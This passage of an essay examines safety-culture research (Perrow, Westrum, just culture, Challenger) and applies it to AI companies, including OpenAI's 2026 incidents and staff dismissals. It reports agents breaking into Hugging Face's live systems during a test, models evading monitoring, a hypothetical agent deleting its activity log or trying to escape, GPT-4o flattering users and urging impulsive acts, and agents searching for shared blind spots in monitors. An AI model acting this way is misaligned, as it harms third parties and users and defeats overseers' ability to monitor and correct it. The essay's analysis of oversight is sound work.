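At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators further. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) adds an example from early self-adjusting controllers, which could run a plant smoothly for a long time and then suddenly begin to swing back and forth. During the smooth period, the controller's inputs varied too little for it to estimate its own settings correctly, so the settings drifted. The swings then provided enough information to correct them, and the plant settled down again. An operator would have seen nothing wrong during the smooth period, and the designers could not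 predict the problem because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant.

Perrow doubted that reorganising would help. He argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, so that everybody responds immediately and in the same way, while complex systems need local control by people close enough to the fault to improvise, and that an organisation can't have both. The high-reliability researchers replied that some organisations do. Their staff make decisions locally but share goals and priorities set by the leadership. On this account, the purpose of culture is to get an engineer to weigh a warning as the chief executive would, so that the engineer can act on it immediately without asking.

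The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured the high-reliability side, since the armed forces had money, discipline, constant training and every reason to be careful, and no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. Sagan found a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Commanders had told the pilots to expect no drills. An officer stopped the fighters by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

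In another case, a safeguard created the danger. In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The bomber was there so that, if communications failed, its crew could report whether the base still existed. A nuclear explosion in the crash would have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He also found that the military had learned less from its near misses than the high-reliability researchers would have expected, partly because secrecy and loyalty discouraged people from discussing them. La Porte objected that his group had never proposed a theory as optimistic as the one Sagan attributed to it. The bear story can support either side, because faults in separate places combined as Perrow predicted, but an officer also improvised as Weick would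 have hoped.

Evidence seems unlikely to settle the dispute between high-reliability research and Perrow's theory. A believer in good habits can explain any accident by saying that the organisation must have lost them, and a follower of Perrow can explain any clean record by saying that the accident is still to come. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two views by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation starts out careful, but staff find quicker ways of working and practice drifts away from written procedure. Then an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, and they can't. On this account, high-reliability research describes how organisations resist the drift, and Perrow's theory describes what happens when an emergency hits an organisation that has drifted badly.

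Shrivastava and colleagues also argued that the inevitability of an accident hardly matters in practice if the accident is likely to come long after the system has closed. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has about a 3% chance of one over 30 years. If the yearly chance is 1 in 20, the 30-year chance is about 79%. Both plants would eventually have an accident if they ran forever, but good habits may explain why the first is much less likely to have one before it closes.

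### Where AI development fits

AI models are complex in Perrow's sense, and probably more so than reactors. Engineers investigating a reactor can consult its design drawings, but nobody drew up a model's weights, and researchers understand only parts of how they work. Williams and Yampolskiy expected that giving AI components a larger role in any system would make the system harder to understand and lead to more normal accidents.

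How tightly coupled AI work is depends on its stage. A developer can stop a training run, keep a copy of the weights and postpone a launch by a month, whereas a reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down and can still melt. There is much less slack once agents are running. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's most severe incident to date.

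Perrow's theory therefore seems to fit large groups of agents better, while the high-reliability research fits decisions about training and release, where there is time to investigate. This division is open to dispute because developers largely choose how tightly coupled their systems are. They could limit the number of agents, make them wait for human approval, or disconnect them from the internet during tests. All of these measures are possible, though they would reduce the speed that customers are paying for.

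The incidents may not be normal accidents either. Perrow distinguished these from the more common kind, in which a component fails in a way that operators can understand. If a test let agents reach the internet because somebody set up the network badly, more careful engineering would have prevented it. A component failure calls for better checks, while Perrow's approach to normal accidents calls for a simpler system with more slack, or no system at all. He thought society should abandon nuclear power, whereas the high-reliability researchers studied nuclear plants as examples of success.

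### Whether the habits transfer

Dietterich proposed in 2018 that people and AI systems working together should form a single high-reliability organisation. The software would monitor its own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies. It would combine several different models, so that one model's error did not decide the result, and it would hold enough information about the team to send each problem to the right person. He cited the US Navy's response to a 1988 disaster as a precedent, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. The cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried an automated defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The Navy then adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers. So an organisation can adopt these habits on purpose, at least after a disaster and with a model to copy, which the Navy had in its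 aircraft carriers.

Dietterich also thought that nobody should use an AI system where the people around it could not achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers at a public event could have a person check every alarm, but an officer wearing a camera with the same software has no time for that when facing somebody who may be armed. The software is equally accurate in both settings, but the organisation can cope with its errors only at the event. Under this test, a frontier developer's decision to release a model would depend on its customers' habits as well as its own.

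His last suggestion was that AI systems should watch staff for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and halt operations if they found them. This is less convincing now than his other suggestions. A mistaken halt usually wastes only time, but some models now try to evade monitoring themselves, so a company would need a reason to trust the one watching its staff.

These habits developed in workplaces that differ from AI companies in at least two ways. Pilots and sailors on a flight deck can be hurt by their own mistakes, whereas the worst harm from AI would fall mostly on people outside the company, many of whom have never used its products. Staff in a nuclear control room also agree on what a meltdown is, while AI researchers disagree about whether the main danger is fraud, cyberattack, extinction or something else, which makes it harder to build habits around the danger. They may not need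 to agree on everything, though. Mowshowitz fears extinction far more than David Robinson does, yet both want AI companies to bring in safety engineers from other industries.

Another obstacle is that rare or distant disasters provide little feedback. High-reliability organisations address this by studying small failures, but until recently AI companies had few serious ones to study. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating thousands of incidents, so a lack of cases is now much less of an excuse. Companies still may not learn from these incidents how a far more capable system would fail.

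Other industries maintain their safety cultures through routine. Crews use checklists and rehearse emergencies until the right response is automatic, but a checklist can't cover a danger nobody has defined. Risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which staff or outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, could provide some of this practice, and a company can rehearse a shutdown without knowing what will make it necessary. The routines have to make sense to the people who follow them. In the discussion of *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, one contributor suggested separating the rules that matter from those that exist to protect somebody from blame, so that staff don't learn to ignore both. The contributor admitted that pointless restrictions were tempting to someone who wanted AI development to slow down anyway, but thought they could never build a culture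 from within.

AI companies also inherited their norms from academic research and start-ups, which have little experience of catastrophe. Academic researchers prize openness and seldom have to consider that their results could be dangerous, while start-up founders prize speed and hire people who like it. These habits are hard to change once a company is established, and a new policy from management won't do much if few of the staff care about it.

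An AI agent, unlike a reactor, may also search for gaps in its containment. Suppose that two safety checks each miss 1 dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. If they share a blind spot, as two monitors built on the same model might, both could miss close to 1 in 100, and an agent that searches for the blind spot could get even more past them. Aircraft carrier crews and computer security teams face opponents who plan, so AI companies may have more to learn from them than from power stations.

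### Robinson's charge against OpenAI

Robinson argued for borrowing from these industries in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, his team worked between the people who built the models and the public, describing what the models did and what could go wrong. He is not a programmer, but the job gave him a wide view of the company's testing.

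Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow as the systems become more capable. This is sound as far as it goes, because a company that finds problems by waiting for them must have some, and the harm each one does depends on what the system can do. Robinson told the interviewer in WBOI's transcript that the method worked well for chatbots, but he thinks that agents acting in the world need far more redundancy. He attributed OpenAI's attachment to the method to its optimism about solving problems as they arise, and to the confidence of people who have succeeded by being confident.

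Research on high-reliability organisations gives him some support. Williams and Yampolskiy list "a limited degree of trial-and-error learning" among the traits that Weick found in these organisations. Nuclear plant staff also learn from failures, but they look for them in drills, near misses and accidents at other plants, and avoid trial and error on the reactor itself.

Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, keeping reactors from melting down or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. This is one employee's recollection, but he oversaw 12 safety reports and would probably have met such people if they had been involved in the launches.

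He proposed two remedies, outside expertise and new alignment science, and in the interview he explained the first with the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box. Airlines expect such mistakes and arrange their checks so that the plane is safe anyway, and he thought governments could require the same of AI companies. The crash at Thule is a warning that backups can create new dangers, so the people he wants OpenAI to hire would have to redesign the safeguards for AI rather than just add more. Tom's Hardware reported that he regretted not staying to fight for such changes but thought the pace inside the company made it nearly impossible.

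OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, notes that in the same week the company shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests. OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its latest models while it strengthened safeguards. These decisions count for more than the statement because the company had to give something up to make them. They show that a test result could stop a launch in a week when the company was under heavy criticism. It would be useful to know how often test results had stopped launches before.

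Joshua Achiam, who shared Robinson's main criticism, thought the failure was recent. He believed practices that had worked a year earlier, for 2025 models, were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents, and that every company had to improve. Robinson also called the need to improve new. Mowshowitz disagreed with both, arguing that a company should prepare for the systems it is about to build. A preoccupation with failure, which means looking for faults before they have hurt anyone, would support his view.

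OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on a belief about how AI will develop. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's explanation that it used to expect a sudden leap to AGI, so it held back GPT-2, an early language model, with more caution than the model's abilities warranted. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

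Miles Brundage and the employee called roon disagreed about iterative deployment, but they were partly talking about different things. Brundage went on to say that people use the term in many senses, and that he should have foreseen it would give them a licence to be sloppy. A company could tell learning from sloppiness by writing down, before each release, the flaws it already knows about and what it expects to learn from the public that tests could not show. If it expects to learn nothing more from the public, the release is not an experiment, though it may still make money.

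The Hugging Face incident does not fit neatly with roon's view that gradual release is what reveals the danger, because it happened during a test, not a release. It certainly taught OpenAI something about its agents, but some of the harm fell on a company that was not running the test.

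## Speaking up and being heard

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation. The employees said no new safeguards followed.

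These two people were free to complain, and top executives replied to them, but the warning had no effect. Whether a warning does any good depends on permission, protection and power, and a company can provide one without the others. Staff have permission if they may raise a concern and know whom to tell and how much they may disclose. They have protection if they keep their jobs, shares and prospects afterwards. They have power if the concern can change a decision, perhaps because whoever receives it must investigate or can delay a launch.

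An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Such channels give employees permission to raise concerns, but the two employees had already reached the executives and lacked somebody willing to slow the tests down.

Hospitals have a similar problem. *Assessment of nurse’s perceived just culture* gives two reasons why front-line staff don't report errors: they fear punishment or blame, and they doubt that a report will improve anything. A promise not to retaliate addresses only the fear. If managers keep the promise but never act on what they hear, staff will probably stop reporting, and the managers may take the lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong.

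Giving employees power doesn't require a company to obey every warning, since some are wrong. The company could name a person who must answer each serious concern in writing by a set date, and let the employee appeal to the board. The two employees would then at least have forced someone to explain in writing why speed mattered more than monitoring. In late October 2026, OpenAI said that when staff replayed the Hugging Face break-in, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the company already knew what had happened, but the result suggests that the employees had asked for something useful.

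### How organisations treat bad news

In 1988 the sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. He thought that leaders create each type through what they care about, because staff soon learn what gets rewarded. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, from a Google research programme on software teams, compares the three types. The table shortens that comparison and includes Westrum's account of how each type reacts to failure.

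| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders care most about | Their own power | Rules and departmental territory | The mission |
| People who bring bad news | Managers punish them | Managers neglect them | Managers train them |
| Contact between departments | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| After a failure | Find a scapegoat | Seek justice | Look for faults in the system |

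Westrum thought that information was only good if it answered the receiver's question, arrived in time and came in a form the receiver could use. Companies can train employees to deliver bad news this way. Bureaucratic organisations often fail to pass on information this well, even without malice. On 11 September 2001, New York police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse, but the warning never reached the firefighters inside.

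Westrum also listed six ways to respond to a sign of trouble. If a tester at an AI company found that an agent had deleted part of its own activity log, managers could order the tester to keep quiet (suppression), confine the finding to one team (encapsulation), or assure everyone that it was a harmless oddity (public relations). They could also correct that one agent (local fix), correct every agent trained the same way (global fix), or investigate why training produced such behaviour and what else it might have produced (inquiry). Westrum linked suppression to pathological organisations, and global fixes and inquiry to generative ones.

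Investigating a concern can be expensive. In 1999 a urologist at Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts noticed that a patient with prostate cancer had previously had a negative biopsy, and then found a second such case. The hospital checked 279 biopsies from the previous two years and found 20 wrong diagnoses. It then hired consultants to check about 6,000 more, told the state authorities and wrote to 88,000 patients. The hospital later reported no measurable loss of patients or money, though other organisations might fare worse.

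Westrum's typology rests mostly on case studies like this one. Systematic tests are rarer, and their results are mixed: some have linked an organisation's type to its patients' outcomes, and others have found no link. It is also easy to call an organisation pathological once something has gone wrong. A large company may have teams of all three types. The executives who put speed ahead of monitoring neglected their messengers, as bureaucratic managers do, but they did so to meet a launch date rather than to follow a rule. The typology has no obvious category for a company whose leaders see moving fast as its mission.

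### Just culture

Staff are more likely to report mistakes if they know which ones will get them punished. The British psychologist James Reason listed a just culture among five elements of safety culture. *The case for change*, an article on aviation workers, lists the other four as an informed, a reporting, a learning and a flexible culture. Reason wanted staff to trust that they could report honest mistakes without punishment, but he didn't want a complete amnesty. If people who took outrageous risks could keep their jobs by reporting them, their colleagues would soon lose respect for the system.

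*Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, an article on hospitals, divides unsafe conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness, and describes how managers should respond to each. They should respond to human error by redesigning the system that made it likely, and to at-risk behaviour, such as a habitual shortcut, with coaching. Recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, may justify discipline. Managers should judge the conduct itself, not the outcome alone.

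At an AI company, one engineer might give an agent internet access by accident, because two settings have nearly the same name. Another leaves the access on because the whole team does and it saves an hour. A third has read a report that this agent tried to escape, but turns the access on to meet a deadline and tells nobody. The first engineer made an error, the second took a risk that managers may have encouraged, and the third was reckless. If, by chance, the first engineer's agent breaks into another company and the third engineer's agent does nothing, a manager who judges by results will punish the first engineer instead of the third.

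For doubtful cases, Reason recommended a substitution test, which involves judging whether a colleague with the same training and experience would probably have done the same thing in that situation. If so, punishing one person won't do much to prevent a repeat. However, if a whole team has become careless, all its members will pass the test. The employer also usually applies the test, which is a problem when the employee under investigation has been criticising the employer.

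### Official critics

A company worried about too much agreement can appoint a devil's advocate, though real dissent may have more influence. In experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people assigned to argue against a group affected its thinking less than people who really disagreed. One likely reason is that people treat a role-player's arguments as a performance and don't need to persuade someone who may already agree with them.

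Discussion groups in an experiment are very different from an AI company. A red team may spend weeks attacking a model, and if it gets the model to explain how to build a weapon, it hardly matters whether its members were worried beforehand. Official critics are therefore probably most useful when they can produce evidence, and least useful when they "play devil's advocate" for ten minutes in a meeting to approve a launch. This exercise may even do harm if people leave the meeting believing they have considered the objections.

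The experiments also suggest that a company should look for the doubters it already has before it assigns anyone the role. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to accept and reward "curmudgeons", whom they describe as pathologically critical thinkers, and to create senior posts for safety staff. But a curmudgeon who is paid to object may come to look like another devil's advocate. It would help to reward objections that led someone to find a fault or run a better test, regardless of what happened to the launch.

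### The GPT-4o update

Some people at OpenAI had sincere doubts about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such models partly by rating their answers and adjusting them to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main rating, which had kept the model from being too eager to please.

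Before a launch, OpenAI ran the model through standard question sets and safety tests, which mostly dealt with malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, comparing a small number of ordinary users' reactions to the model with reactions to the old version. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what the company informally called "vibe checks". The model did well on the question sets and the trial users liked it, but some of the experienced staff said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

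None of the testers identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' vague unease, despite good test results. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

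OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff knew something was wrong. The model was flattering people, but it was also confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

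The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by measuring users' approval. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. The standard question sets didn't share this bias, but none of them tested for sycophancy. The testers were therefore the only part of the review likely to catch it.

The right decision was not obvious. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. Suppose that 5 in every 100 updates have a serious hidden flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 but also about 19 of the 95 good ones. Their unease would be correct in 4 of 23 cases, or about 17%. That is too low to justify cancelling a launch, but it is more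 than three times the 5% rate among all updates and would easily justify a few more days of testing.

The testers' report that "it feels off" was honest, but too vague for an executive with a launch date to do much with. They could have used those days to make their warning more specific, for example by showing both versions of the model a terrible business plan and comparing their praise. This is roughly what Westrum meant by training messengers.

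OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on qualitative signals even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and list the known limitations of even small updates. Testers were already allowed to object, and the promise about blocking launches would give their objections some power. But OpenAI did not say who would decide or how much unease would be enough to block a launch.

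OpenAI shelved Astra in September 2026 after finding the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. But Astra had failed the company's tests, and the promise made in 2025 matters most when a model passes its tests and experienced people still don't like it.

### The three dismissals

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly criticised the speed or safety of AI development. On 11 September, about three weeks before he was fired, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

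Much of the dispute concerns chain-of-thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI used it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs for models that would write out less of their reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI had also authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

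Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and was investigating the break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while the vice president for research and safety wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new OpenAI model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

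OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. A frontier developer does have secrets worth protecting, and many people who fear AI would especially want its designs kept safe. Self-deleting messages also remove evidence that could clear someone. If critics could break confidentiality rules that applied to everyone else, the rules would not last long.

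The researchers deny that they leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies being the news site's source. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

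Wang's case is the easiest to judge by the just-culture test. She said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove this access, but it had not, and she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. If that is accurate, she made a human error, and the remedy was to remove the access. Firing someone for it would teach everyone else not to report their mistakes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

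For Korbak, the substitution test depends on what his colleagues did. He said that self-deleting messages were standard security practice in Silicon Valley. If other OpenAI staff used them with outside researchers, his conduct was at most an at-risk habit, and the company should have told people to stop. If he ignored a clear instruction not to use them, the case for discipline is stronger. The same applies to Balesni, but his case also depends on whether the proposal he sent Greenblatt really contained no secrets.

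Just culture only partly fits this dispute. Reason's scheme mainly concerns people who did not intend the harm, like a nurse who gives the wrong dose. Someone who passes on information usually does so deliberately, and may think it a duty. Whether that decision was acceptable depends on the company's rules about outside contact. The three researchers complained that nobody knew what those rules now were, and asked for clear ones in their letter to OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic had recently given its own staff a fairly simple rule, which was to share information with METR's embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's) except in certain categories, such as model design.

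In its October statements, OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had shared, who received it or which policy they had broken. It is also not known who spoke to The Information. Investigators interviewed other employees besides these three. The best evidence of whether OpenAI applied its rules evenly would be a comparison with any of them who had done similar things and kept their jobs. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the company to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence.

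Both readings could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a real breach and acted faster because the people involved were troublesome. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sides mostly with the researchers but accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal in public.

Whichever reading is correct, the effect on other employees is the same, because they have to act on what they can see. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers' worry that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". Before the dismissals, they wrote, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. The researchers are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff about this. But an engineer has good reason to be careful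 after reading that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, and that they say nobody put the reasons in writing.

An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors and preserving the ability to monitor models. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. In mid-November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. This is evidence against the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to shut METR out, but the announcement doesn't make clear what employees can safely say to the assessors.

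### From exit contracts to whistleblower law

OpenAI's reputation had made people suspicious before the dismissals. Until May 2024 it asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed these terms, Sam Altman apologised. The company dropped them and released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat alone may have kept people quiet, since few would risk most of their savings to test it. The terms were especially damaging because former employees are otherwise freer to speak than current ones.

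In June 2024 a group of current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes the letter's main demand, that researchers be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation. The signatories asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered concerns about risk, to let staff contact boards, regulators and independent experts anonymously, and to support open criticism. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and that many of the dangers of AI did not involve any.

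Their last request was more controversial. They wanted companies not to retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after the other routes had failed. Agreeing would mean trusting each employee to judge what counted as a risk and when the other routes had failed, but refusing would mean asking the public to rely on the same executives the employee had failed to persuade.

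Politicians from both American parties took up the issue that summer. Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* notes that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In their *Letter to OpenAI*, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked how the company handled employees' concerns. They noted that it required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such policies itself. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked what OpenAI had changed in its employee agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

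California then turned some of these demands into law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives whistleblowers some protection. In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

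| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU law |
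| Whom they can tell | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |

The Californian law, SB 53, covers fewer people but includes some dangers that are legal, as the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Those dangers must be catastrophic, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would not protect a tester who thought GPT-4o was too flattering, or an engineer outside the safety teams who noticed something alarming. The EU directive would cover that engineer, but only if the company seemed to be breaking the law.

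SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation and response, and must pass reports to its directors at least every quarter. These rules give employees a little influence as well as protection, because managers who decide to do nothing must tell the employee, and the board will also find out.

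SB 53 would protect OpenAI's three researchers only in part. It doesn't protect what they told METR and Greenblatt, because neither is among the recipients the law lists. It could protect their warnings to executives. If the researchers persuaded a court that those warnings met the law's conditions and contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. OpenAI has not publicly explained why it would have done so.

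## How known problems come to seem acceptable

Employees can warn their managers only about problems they still see as problems. If a fault recurs without causing harm, people may keep recording, discussing and even repairing it without thinking of it as dangerous. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a known departure from the safe standard because it has not yet caused harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch a shuttle with a flaw it had known about for years.

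### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but it was 36°F (2°C) at lift-off. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Morton Thiokol managers overruled their engineers under pressure from NASA.

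Vaughan read the documents in the National Archives and found that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch and had followed it consistently, though she had expected to find managers who had broken the rules. Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings in flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to stop it happening again.

The trouble at NASA came from repeating the same cycle. Engineers found an O-ring that hot gas had partly eroded. They acknowledged the danger, ran tests and found an explanation, and at one stage they added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. Reviewers accepted the remaining risk. The next flight's safe return seemed to confirm the explanation, and the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. Because a second O-ring had always held the gas in, NASA waived its own requirement instead of halting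 flights to redesign the joint. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that the agency "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

The standard could move a long way like this without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose reviewers accept any erosion up to 20% worse than the worst they have accepted before. After ten such decisions, they could be accepting about six times the original damage (1.2^10 is about 6.2).

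Diane Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the engineers did not see the pattern as it developed. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and the engineers concluded that their repair had worked. Other signals seemed weak because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. When damage became frequent, it became routine, and staff took the repetition as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

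NASA stopped flying to correct faults that plainly threatened to bring a shuttle down, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay launches to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior managers reviewed every launch, but they relied on the project engineers for information, so each level of review approved what the level below had concluded. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and nobody was hiding it, but the people responsible for oversight couldn't see how serious it was.

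### Rule-breaking and learning from experience

Someone who knowingly breaks a rule usually conceals the breach, whereas people who normalise a danger may break no rules, because they have openly changed or waived the relevant one. NASA staff even took their compliance as evidence of safety, believing that they had done everything possible by following all the procedures. Punishment and audits may deter rule-breakers, but an auditor at NASA would have found most of the paperwork in order.

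Normalisation is hard to distinguish from sensible learning, because both begin when people revise a standard in light of experience. Organisations should relax a standard that proves stricter than necessary. For example, if a monitoring tool at an AI company raises an alarm whenever an agent opens a particular harmless file, engineers should adjust the tool.

Whether relaxing a standard is justified depends mainly on what people know when they relax it. An engineer who understands why a seal survives some erosion can say how much would be too much, and in what weather the reasoning would no longer hold, but someone who knows only that the shuttle came back can't. The presidential commission that investigated *Challenger* found that neither NASA nor its contractor understood the O-ring anomalies, and that they had accepted growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time".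 Comparing each new exception with the original standard also helps, because it makes a large total change visible even when the latest step is small.

### What a clean record proves

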